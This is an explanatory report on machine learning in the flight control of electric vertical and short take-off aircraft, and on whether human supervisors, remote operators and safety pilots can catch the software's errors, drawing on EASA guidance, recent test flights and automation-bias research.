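# Human oversight of machine-learning flight control in electric vertical and short takeoff aircraft

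## The aircraft and the flying tasks given to machine learning

An electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, or eVTOL, takes off from and lands on a small pad, usually using several rotors, each with its own electric motor. An electric short take-off and landing aircraft, or eSTOL, is an aeroplane that needs only a very short strip of ground. Companies are developing both kinds to carry cargo or a few passengers on flights ranging from short trips across a city to journeys of a few hundred miles. Industry and regulators call the field advanced air mobility. Yamac Sagirli, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Human-AI Collaboration in Advanced Air Mobility*, expect the first passenger services to have a pilot on board, and they cite industry roadmaps that put fully autonomous flight after 2035. A few companies, including Wisk in California and EHang in China, have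 built passenger aircraft without a pilot's seat.

Engineers have proposed machine learning for much of the work that a pilot would otherwise do. The usual proposal for handling the software's mistakes is to have a person supervise it from the aircraft or the ground. How much this supervision helps depends on which piece of software errs and what the aircraft is doing at the time.

### Rotors, wings and the passage between them

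An eVTOL uses many small rotors instead of a helicopter's one large rotor, because electric motors are light, need no shared gearbox and change their thrust quickly. EHang's two-seat EH216-S has sixteen propellers and no wing, so it relies on its propellers for lift throughout the flight. Most other designs add a wing. Beta Technologies' A250 has four propellers to lift it and a separate one to push it forward, while the propellers of Joby Aviation's S4 tilt from vertical to horizontal once it is in the air.

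The wing is there to save energy. Momentum theory, the standard first estimate for any rotor, gives the least power that can hold an aircraft in a hover:

P = √(T³ / 2ρA)

Here T is the thrust, which equals the weight, ρ is the air density and A is the total area that the rotors sweep. For example, the formula gives a hover power of about 280 kilowatts for a 2,000 kg aircraft with 40 square metres of rotor area, and real losses raise this towards 400 kilowatts. The same aircraft needs roughly 120 kilowatts to fly on its wing at 60 metres a second with a lift-to-drag ratio of 12. A minute of hovering therefore uses about as much energy as three minutes of cruise.

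Batteries store far less energy per kilogram than fuel, so reserves are small. US rules for daytime flight in good visibility require an aeroplane to carry thirty minutes of spare fuel and a helicopter twenty. Since 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let winged eVTOLs carry the twenty-minute reserve if they can land vertically anywhere along the route. The energy for twenty minutes of cruise would keep the example aircraft hovering for about six minutes, perhaps less, because a nearly empty battery delivers less power.

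Transition is the phase between hover and cruise in which the wing takes over the aircraft's weight from the rotors. A wing's lift grows with the square of speed, so at half the lowest speed at which the wing could support the whole aircraft, it carries only a quarter of the weight. The rotors must carry the rest while the aircraft accelerates, and their wash changes the forces on the wing and tail. The split between wing and rotors changes from second to second. Before landing, the aircraft goes through transition in reverse, close to the ground and with the battery at its lowest charge.

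No pilot could fly these aircraft by setting each motor by hand. *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (2026), a paper from the Chinese eVTOL maker Aerofugia, describes the usual arrangement. Even in manual flight, the pilot's stick movement goes to the flight control computers, which calculate the forces and turning moments needed, divide them among the motors, tilt mechanisms and control surfaces, and send the commands. Sensors measure the resulting motion, and the cycle repeats. Because there are more motors than motions to control, many combinations of thrust can produce the same movement, and after a motor fails the computers must find a new combination immediately.

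### The short take-off aeroplane

An eSTOL aircraft avoids transition, because its wing carries the weight from take-off to touchdown. The difficulty is to make a wing work at very low speed. The slowest speed at which it can hold the aircraft up is

V = √(2W / ρSC)

where W is the weight, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing's shape and airflow can produce. Designers raise C by placing a row of electric propellers along the wing and blowing their air over large flaps, which turn it downwards. This is blown lift. If blowing triples C, the minimum speed falls to 58% of its former value. The ground run, which goes roughly with the square of speed, falls to about a third.

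However, a blown wing relies on the motors for some of its lift. In an ordinary light aeroplane, an engine failure removes thrust, but the wing still produces lift. If a motor on a blown wing fails during a slow approach, the section of wing behind it also loses lift, and the aircraft tends to roll towards that side unless the flight computer adjusts the other motors. The aircraft also cannot hover, so if something blocks the landing site, it has to climb away and make another approach.

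The length of runway an eSTOL aircraft needs is changing. In October 2026, the US company Electra landed its two-seat EL2 demonstrator on a pad 62 feet square at a Manhattan heliport and took off again, according to *Electra Operates Blown-lift EL2 Ultra Short Hybrid at Manhattan Heliport* (2026) in the trade publication Aviation International News (AIN). For the much larger EL9, a planned nine-passenger aircraft, Electra has advertised a ground run of about 150 feet. An eSTOL aircraft therefore still needs a strip and a clear approach, but the strip may be a car park or a barge. Electra's aircraft are also hybrids. The EL9 will carry a gas-turbine generator for a range of more than 500 miles, according to Electronic Design's *Safran Turbogenerator to Power EL9 Hybrid-Electric STOL Aircraft* (2026), so the tight battery limits of an eVTOL apply to it only in part.

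### Four tasks at four speeds

Flying either kind of aircraft breaks down into four tasks, which run at very different speeds.

| Task | What it settles | Timescale | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Whether to go, by which route, with what charge in reserve | Minutes to hours | Route calculation from forecast winds and performance tables |
| Navigation | Where the aircraft is | Seconds | Satellite positioning, inertial sensors, radio beams |
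| Guidance | Which path to fly next, including around other traffic | Seconds | Waypoints, written rules, precomputed tables |
| Control | How much thrust from each motor, how far each surface moves | Fractions of a second | Feedback formulas that engineers tune in advance |

Machine learning is already used to plan airliner flights. Since 2021, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used Flyways, a program from Airspace Intelligence that predicts traffic and weather and suggests better routes, which the dispatcher can accept or refuse. A planner for eVTOLs would also have to predict energy use, and its errors would show up late. For example, if it underestimated a headwind, the plan could look sound before takeoff but leave the aircraft short of charge twenty minutes into the flight.

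The leading candidate for machine learning in navigation is working out the aircraft's position from camera images. The Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA studied a system in which a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers, finds the runway in a video image. Ordinary geometry then uses the runway's outline to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. Such a system would replace or back up the satellite signal and radio beam that guide automatic landings today.

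The information a network can extract from an image depends on the sensor that supplies it. *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* lists the sensors' weak points: fog and rain scatter lidar pulses, sudden changes of light between tall buildings disrupt cameras, and radar picks up false echoes in dense streets. A car can carry more sensors with little penalty, but each one on an eVTOL adds weight and draws power needed for flight. Combining sensors averages out random noise but cannot fill a gap or correct a bias that they share, and all of them have trouble detecting thin cables and glass.

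The best-known proposal for guidance concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed in advance the best turn for a vast number of possible encounters and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks of a few megabytes. The networks take the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft and score each of five instructions, from no turn to a sharp turn left or right. But they only approximate the table, so a small error in the scores can reverse the turn near the point where the best choice changes from left to right.

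Control is the fastest task. A conventional control law reacts to a gust after it has moved the aircraft, and engineers fix the strength of that reaction in advance. Neural-Fly, which Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published in 2022, adds a learned estimate of the wind's force so the controller can cancel it sooner. They trained it on twelve minutes of flight data and flew it on a small drone in a wind tunnel. Passenger aircraft, however, still use conventional software for the inner control loop, the layer that corrects attitude and motor thrust many times a second.

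Vidal Franco and Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, find proposed uses across the same range, from perception through guidance and control to autonomous decision-making. Errors in the slower tasks pass to the faster ones without any sign of trouble in the faster tasks. If the navigation software places the landing pad thirty metres too far to the left, guidance will plot a sensible path to the wrong spot and control will follow it precisely. Every instrument that measures how steady the flight is will then show a good approach.

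### Written rules, frozen networks and networks that keep learning

In hand-written automation, an engineer turns a requirement into instructions. If the software is to begin a climb below a certain height, some line of the program contains that height, and an inspector can find it. A learned component has no such line, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers together, which training adjusts until the outputs match the examples well enough.

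The developer can then freeze the network, so that the numbers never change after testing. A frozen network will normally give the same output for the same input on the same hardware, so it is poorly described by the phrase "non-deterministic behavior", which *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* applies to learned models. But nobody can test every image a camera might deliver, and a tester cannot tell from the numbers what the network will do with an untested one.

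If a network continues to learn in flight, the software flying the aircraft also becomes slightly different from the version that passed the tests. Two aircraft in the same fleet could behave differently after a week on different routes. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. NASA tried both on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s, first with a network trained beforehand on wind-tunnel data and then with one that adjusted itself in the air. Learning in flight was appealing because an aircraft with a damaged wing or a jammed control surface might relearn how to fly in time to avoid a crash.

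Neural-Fly falls between the two. It estimates the wind force as φ(x)·a, where φ is a fixed network, x is the drone's state and a is a short list of weights that the software updates continuously in flight. Adapting only these weights is far easier to analyse than adapting a whole network.

### What "autonomous" means on the brochure

An aircraft can fly itself without machine learning in its flight controls. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, uses conventional automation to pick an airport, fly there and land a light aeroplane after a passenger presses a button.

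When Wisk presented its Generation 6 air taxi in 2022, it similarly described decision-making software that follows logic and set procedures and gives deterministic results. EHang says its aircraft fly routes fixed before take-off while a command centre monitors them. Reliable Robotics, which automates Cessna Caravan cargo aeroplanes, won FAA acceptance of its certification plan in 2023 without asking for special conditions or exemptions, an approach that suits conventional software much better than learned software.

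Other developers say they use machine learning, usually for perception. Airbus used it for image recognition in the ATTOL project, in which an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed with the help of cameras by 2020. Merlin, a Boston company, applies language processing to air traffic controllers' radio calls. Companies seldom publish a component-by-component account, so passengers and supervisors can infer little from the word "autonomous" alone about what kind of error to expect. The term "GPS-free" is no more informative. Wisk, for example, plans to land without satellite positioning at a new test pad in Hollister, California, and has mounted its own radio transceivers on the pad to test precision navigation in poor visibility, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

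### Where the programmes stood in December 2026

When AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) appeared on 1 December, no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate, the design approval required for regular passenger service, and nobody had bought an air taxi ticket that year. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* states that the agency has finished adapting its operating rules to powered-lift aircraft, its category for aircraft that rise vertically and cruise on a wing. Makers still have to prove their designs, starting with a certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular aircraft must meet. *FAA Awards Certification Basis for Electra’s ‘Ultra Short’ Hybrid-Electric Aircraft* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Electra received one for the EL9 in July 2026, joining Archer Aviation, Joby and Beta.

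Uncertified aircraft are flying real missions under the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, created by a June 2025 executive order. The programme pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators, and the FAA will use the experience to write further rules. In March 2026 the government chose eight projects, which now span 28 states. Beta flew the first missions in July with its CX300, relaying a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. The CX300 is related to the A250 but takes off from a runway, and Beta is certifying it first. In August Joby still aimed to carry its first passengers under the programme before the end of the year, according to Ryan (2026) in *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights*. Joby's S4 joined the CX300 for flights in Florida in October, according to AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026).

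Three manufacturers are testing autonomy in the programme, and AIN notes that only Elroy Air is doing so on an eVTOL. Its Chaparral, a hybrid cargo aircraft, made the programme's first uncrewed flights in Louisiana in late August. The other two use Cessna Caravans. Joby flew one from coast to coast with an operator monitoring from the ground and a safety pilot on board. Joby says the pilot did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another in Albuquerque with a safety pilot on board and a remote pilot in California. Much of the programme's experience with self-flying aircraft therefore comes from a stable, fuel-burning aeroplane that can glide, and that experience carries over poorly to hovering or to the transition between hover and forward flight.

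The first flight of Wisk's Generation 6 consisted of a vertical take-off, a hover and gentle manoeuvres. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) described a test plan that leaves higher speeds and the transition to wing-borne flight for later. Tests at the Hollister pad start with a piloted Bell 206 helicopter carrying sensor packages, followed by autonomous hover tests of the Generation 6 in phases that run into early 2028. Archer has agreed to buy Wisk from Boeing and expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026.

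Electra hopes to bring the EL9 into service from 2030. In September 2026 the company announced pilot-programme flights in Virginia that used helicopter-style instrument procedures. In November the US Air Force awarded it $4.7 million for ground and flight tests (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Electra $4.7 Million for Hybrid-Electric Aircraft Testing*).

EHang is the furthest along in certification. The EH216-S holds Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates, and its operators hold the certificate for pilotless passenger flights. But the company is still not allowed to sell tickets to the public in Hefei, its main site. EHang's chief executive said a serious accident to a piloted light aircraft in late June had made regulators cautious about the whole sector, though the accident had no direct link to EHang (Wu, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, National Business Daily). The company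 withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also dates a sector-wide slowdown in approvals to the end of June, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes the delay as indefinite.

EHang's flight record is large for this industry. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026), published by a Chinese state outlet, reports a company executive's count of more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. EHang puts the total for the EH216 series at nearly 100,000 flights. Even if none of those flights ended in a serious accident, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three in 100,000 flights, and only for flights like those already made. *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at less than one in 100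 million flight hours.

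## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Flight records are still far too short to prove that a self-flying aircraft is safe enough, so companies and regulators also rely on people to oversee it. This is usually called keeping a person "in the loop". The term covers both a pilot holding the stick and an operator two thousand miles away who hears nothing unless an alarm sounds, although the two could prevent very different accidents.

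### What happens if the person does nothing

A person is in the loop if the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. A person is on the loop if the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the person can stop or change what it does. A person is out of the loop if nobody can change the action before it takes effect.

Airliners already use two of these arrangements for collision avoidance. When two aircraft come too close, a system called TCAS displays an order to climb or descend. On most airliners the pilots then have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre by hand, which puts them in the loop. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilots disconnect it, which puts them on the loop. Distracted pilots are safer with the autopilot, because it doesn't wait for them to act. But if the order is wrong, the autopilot starts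 to follow it at once, while pilots flying by hand can refuse it before the manoeuvre begins.

An aircraft in flight also has limited time to wait for approval. Suppose an eVTOL arrives over a blocked landing pad and its software requests a ground operator's approval to use another. Hovering drains the battery quickly, so a designer would have to set a time limit, after which the aircraft goes to the other pad without approval. The operator is in the loop until the limit expires, and after that can only cancel a diversion that has already begun.

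These relations apply to individual decisions, so one person can have all three during the same flight. A ground operator might have to approve any change of destination, be able to stop an approach, and have no influence over the thrust of each motor. Even a pilot holding the stick is out of the loop for motor thrust, because the inner control loop corrects it faster than anyone could react.

Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, to describe someone who has working controls but has lost track of what the automation is doing. A supervisor whose role is designed to be "on the loop" can therefore still be out of the loop in the psychological sense.

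### Watching, intervening, deciding and answering

"Oversight" can mean watching a flight, being able to intervene in it, having final authority over it or being responsible for it. Watching means receiving information about the flight and paying attention to it. Being able to intervene means having a control that can still change the outcome. Having final authority means that the aircraft follows the person's command when the person and the software disagree, and being responsible means being accountable for the result.

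A person can have one of these without the others. A passenger following the flight on a moving map can watch but not intervene. A ground operator may have a "land now" command but no view of what lies under the aircraft. An Airbus pilot can steer by hand, but in normal operation the flight computers keep the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick. The software therefore has final authority over that limit. Someone who was not watching can still be responsible, though US law currently gives both final authority and responsibility to the pilot in command.

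The same distinction applies to the software. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) points out that being able to calculate a new route does not give an air taxi the authority to take it.

Splitting these functions between people and machines creates work. Natasha Neogi of NASA and her co-authors describe an "authority-responsibility mismatch", in which one party has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor the other, on top of any other duties. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues give the example of an automatic hover mode, which engineers proposed after studies found eVTOLs hard to control as lift passes from the wing to the rotors. The mode could switch itself on below a certain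 speed, or slow the aircraft all the way to a chosen hover point. Either version relieves the pilot of a difficult task, but may then require frequent checks of the displays to know what the aircraft is about to do.

People are not necessarily bad at monitoring in general. Neogi and colleagues note that the Fitts report, a much-cited early study of how to divide work between people and machines, called people poor *passive* monitors. If the weakness comes partly from having nothing to do except watch, a designer can reduce it by changing the task.

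The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, takes a similar view. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for a workable role with training, responsibility, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether they can realistically expect the person to fill that role when things go wrong.

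### EASA's levels, from 1A to 3B

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to the person. Its 2024 guidance covered systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, published in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3, "advanced automation", where the person may be remote or absent. The paper was open for comment until 12 August and is not binding, but EASA intends it to inform later rules.

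*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a private summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes the sub-levels, which match the three loop relations only roughly.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Decides and acts | In the loop |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts | In the loop |
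| 2A, cooperation | Selects and carries out actions to help the person reach a goal | Keeps full control and can override at any moment | On the loop |
| 2B, collaboration | Does the same as a teammate, with a shared goal and a shared picture of the situation | Can override at any moment, and remains mainly responsible | On the loop |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Safeguards from a distance and steps in when alerted | On the loop, after an alert |
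| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing during the flight | Out of the loop |

Below these is Level 0, for software that analyses information in the background with no direct user and no link to a decision.

The levels describe how people use a system, so the same network can appear at several of them. One example is Daedalean's runway-finding network, a use case in EASA's 2024 guidance. Using it to outline the runway on a pilot's display resembles Level 1A, and using it to steer an automatic landing while a pilot watches resembles Level 2A. If a person on the ground hears about that landing only when an alarm sounds, the use resembles Level 3A. The network would misplace the runway equally often in all three cases, but the chance that somebody sees and corrects the mistake would differ.

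Level 3A matters most for aircraft without a pilot, and its meaning has changed. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* described an earlier version of the scheme, in which the person at Level 3A supervised the system and could override it when safety or security required. Proposed Issue 03 introduces "remote oversight". According to the private summary, the person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and so relies on the system to find and report errors.

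This arrangement suits failures that the aircraft can detect, such as a dead motor or a low battery. It helps much less with errors that the software makes with high confidence. If the navigation software gets the landing pad's location wrong and no other sensor data conflicts with it, the person on the ground receives no alert and has no reason to look. The quality of the alerting therefore limits how good remote oversight can be. Proposed Issue 03 also allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent automatic system replaces the person watching.

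### Five people who might catch the error

Job titles vary between companies, so it is safer to define each role by where the person sits and what they can command.

| Role | Place | What the person can command | Usual relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in control | On board | The aircraft's motion from moment to moment, through the flight computers | In the loop |
| Safety pilot | On board | The same, but only if the automation goes wrong | On the loop |
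| Remote pilot | On the ground | The flight of one aircraft, over the command link | In or on the loop |
| Remote supervisor | On the ground | High-level orders, such as divert or land, to one or more aircraft | On the loop, sometimes only after an alert |
| Passenger with an emergency button | On board | One preset action | Out of the loop until the button is pressed |

A remote supervisor relies more than a remote pilot on the aircraft's own software to make an order work. A remote pilot who sees a crane ahead can order a left turn, whereas a remote supervisor can order a diversion but the onboard software must plot the new path. If the software has not detected the crane, that path may go through it. Neogi and colleagues add that a person overseeing several fast, heavy aircraft would deal with them differently from either a pilot or an airline dispatcher, so experience with those jobs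 is a limited guide.

An emergency button is useful if it activates something independent of whatever has failed. In a light aeroplane with Garmin's Autoland, a passenger can press a button to have a computer take over from an ill pilot and land. In an aircraft that already flies itself, a "land now" button might help if there is smoke in the cabin or a passenger is sick, but it cannot correct the flight software's mistakes if the same software carries out the landing.

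### Two overseers and no inputs: Joby's Caravan

Joby's coast-to-coast Caravan flight in September 2026 had one overseer on board and others on the ground. Joby acquired the technology that flew the aircraft when it bought the autonomy company Xwing in 2024. Browning (2026) reports in *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* that the aircraft left Concord, California, on 8 September and stopped at Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina before landing on the Outer Banks of North Carolina.

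According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the Caravan covered 3,199 miles and taxied, took off, navigated and landed by itself, without any input from the safety pilot. People supervised it from up to 2,323 miles away, at Joby's autonomy headquarters in California and at the Shaw base.

The safety pilot was on the loop, with working controls in reach and no other aircraft to look after. The position of the people on the ground depends on details such as who chose the detours around thunderstorms, which Joby credited to the aircraft in its announcement. If the software chose the new routes and an operator let them stand, the operator was on the loop, but if an operator chose them and sent them to the aircraft, the operator was in the loop for guidance.

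Public descriptions of the tour blur the roles further. When the Caravan reached Salt Lake City on its way back, The Salt Lake Tribune's *A plane controlled from California just landed in Utah* (2026) called the person in Concord, 700 miles away, the aircraft's pilot, and said the safety pilot was on board "as a passenger" to meet FAA requirements. At the same event, Utah's aeronautics director spoke of "supervised autonomous flight". A reader could conclude that the Caravan was flown remotely or that it needed no pilot anywhere. The safety pilot was there to take over if the software failed, which a passenger could not have done.

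The absence of control inputs is good evidence that the automation worked on those days, but weak evidence of how often a pilot has to intervene. If the crossing consisted of four flights, one between each pair of stops, and a safety pilot had to step in on one flight in three, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing no interventions, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. Joby has a longer record than this. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports the company's count of more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for the system.

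We learn even less about the overseers from a flight without interventions. If nothing went wrong, nobody had an error to catch. If nobody noticed a small error, such as an approach slightly off the centreline, nobody would have intervened either. The ground team also never had to manage alone, because a pilot was at the controls. Joby's president of operations told the newspaper that flights without a pilot on board would probably begin in 2027.

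### Two pilots who left Autoland alone

In the first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland, the software backed up the pilots. Autoland is conventional automation, so it falls outside EASA's AI levels, even though it can take over an entire flight. A person can start it by pressing a button, but according to The Air Current, it also starts by itself after the aircraft has spent long enough in Emergency Descent Mode, another Garmin feature, which brings the aircraft to a lower altitude when cabin pressure falls.

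On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, according to Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time*. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, as designed. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Both pilots got out unaided, and AOPA, the US pilots' association, reports that neither needed medical treatment.

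Autoland's automated messages had reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator said this was wrong. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator said that both pilots were fit to fly and left the system in control as a "conservative judgment". The operator's statements fit together if the system started itself and the pilots then chose not to take back control, although the article's title could suggest that they switched it on. The operator has an interest in showing that its crew stayed in charge. The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that it was investigating, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

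If the operator is right, the pilots were on the loop throughout the descent and landing. They would have been out of the loop if they had passed out, even with the same software, controls and flight path. Nobody on the ground could tell the difference from the aircraft's movements, because a crew makes no inputs whether it has decided to wait or is unconscious. A control centre that sees no response from a safety pilot would have the same problem.

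The pilots may also have been right to leave the system in control. They were dealing with a pressure failure, and the system was already flying them to an airport. Taking control from a system that is working well can make matters worse, so good oversight includes knowing when not to intervene. We cannot know whether these two pilots would have landed as safely by hand.

### What must be true for oversight to prevent an accident

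The claim that a person makes a self-flying aircraft safe is really a claim about particular moments. The machine has made an error that will end in an accident if nobody acts. The person prevents the accident only if five things are true:

1. The person notices that something is wrong, whether unaided or through an alarm.
2. Enough time remains to understand the problem, act, and let the aircraft respond.
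3. The person has a control that can correct this particular error, and the aircraft obeys it.
4. The person is not occupied elsewhere, for example with another aircraft.
5. The person does better than the machine would have done if left alone.

Being responsible for an accident is not part of being in the loop. Naming someone who will answer for an accident may encourage that person or their employer to prepare well, but it doesn't give the person more time or more controls to respond once an error has happened.

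Because all five conditions must hold together, the chance of a rescue is a product:

s = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the probability that one condition holds, given that those before it on the list hold. If all five are 90%, the person prevents about 59% of the accidents. If four are 100% and the chance of having enough time is 10%, the person prevents 10%. The share of accidents prevented can never exceed the smallest of the five probabilities, so a better display or more training does little if the main problem is too little time.

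These probabilities have to describe the moments when the machine fails, which may be unusually hard for the person too. Fog that causes errors in a camera-based navigation system also obscures the view of a supervisor watching the same camera. A line of storms can send several aircraft off their routes at once, so a supervisor is likely to be busiest when any one of them most needs attention. A test in clear weather with one aircraft would therefore give too favourable a value for s.

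People also make mistakes of their own. If the machine alone would cause e accidents per million flights, and the person's unnecessary or clumsy interventions cause f more, the total with a person overseeing is

e(1 − s) + f

Oversight reduces accidents only if the person prevents more accidents than their mistaken interventions cause. Suppose the software alone would cause ten accidents per million flights, the person prevents 59% of them, and mistaken interventions add two. The total falls from 10 to about 6. Now suppose improved software would cause only one accident per million flights, while the person still prevents 59% of accidents and adds two. The total rises from 1 to about 2.4. These figures are invented, but they show that oversight that reduces accidents with poor software can increase them once the software is very good.

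A serious counterargument is that people can handle events nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and in more than 45% of the malfunction cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure to follow. They conclude that the indirect flight control systems of eVTOLs will depend on people to improvise in this way for the foreseeable future. However, the incidents were chosen because the pilots succeeded, so they cannot show how often pilots succeed. A pilot in the cockpit also has information and controls that a remote supervisor may lack.

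The five conditions are also harder to meet in some tasks than in others. A dispatcher who doubts the wind forecast in a flight plan can spend ten minutes checking it and then cancel the flight. If a learned controller sends the wrong thrust command to a motor during transition, thirty metres above the ground, the same dispatcher would have to notice, decide and act within a second or two, with no control over individual motors.

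## Whether the person notices that the machine is wrong

Noticing the error is the first of the five conditions for preventing an accident. Unlike a dispatcher who spends ten minutes checking a wind forecast because he has begun to doubt it, someone supervising a self-flying aircraft usually has no reason for doubt, because the aircraft flew correctly yesterday and appears to be flying correctly now. Plans for highly automated flight still rely on that person to notice errors. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes proposals for single-pilot airliners in which one pilot would supervise the automation continuously and remain responsible for detecting anomalies.

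### Fading attention, misplaced trust and a wrong picture

Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Air traffic controllers are at risk because they sit watching screens through shifts that regularly last more than six hours. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* notes that combining little physical activity with constant attention reliably makes people worse at detecting rare events.

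Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It can lead a supervisor to follow a wrong instruction, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. It can affect even an alert supervisor in the first minute of a shift, before boredom sets in.

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of what is going on. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor can lose awareness at any level. They might not see a second aircraft, might see it without realising that it is on the assigned landing pad, or might realise this without foreseeing that it will still be there in twenty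 seconds.

Vigilance decrement and automation bias can cause a loss of situation awareness. A poor display can too, even in someone alert and sceptical. These causes need different remedies. Shorter shifts help against fading attention but do little for a rested supervisor who trusts a wrong map. That supervisor needs a second, independent source of information.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation makes people worse at supervising it comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including checking that the automation works.

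Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Plant managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

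Bainbridge also identified a problem that would remain even if the monitor's attention never faded. A computer may be used for a task because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can. The person then cannot check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. In collision avoidance, for example, a supervisor cannot recalculate the best turn, but may be able to see that the chosen turn leads towards a hill.

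The half-hour limit affects some supervisors more than others. A pilot on a fifteen-minute eVTOL flight gets a break from watching at every landing, but a remote supervisor may watch one flight after another for a whole shift. An eSTOL flight of several hundred miles could keep its pilot watching for hours. Bainbridge's "impossible" is probably too strong for monitoring in general, since vigilance usually declines without disappearing.

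*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, concluded that the ironies remained even though computers had become faster and more reliable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the way this tradition treats variation in human behaviour as a weakness. A supervisor who strays from the usual scan may catch an error that no designer thought of. That is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't tell us how often they would catch such an error.

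### How often people catch the automation's mistakes

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In four half-hour sessions, the participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

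After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of its misses, compared with roughly four-fifths for people whose routine kept changing. But when participants had no other task, they monitored very well with either routine. The constant routine seems to have led busy people to turn their attention elsewhere. A safety pilot with nothing else to do may therefore be a better monitor than a lone pilot who also handles the radio and the passengers.

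Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in 1999 by giving students a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked from the gauges alone. The gauges were accurate for both groups, so the students with the aid had the information they needed but relied on the aid to point it out.

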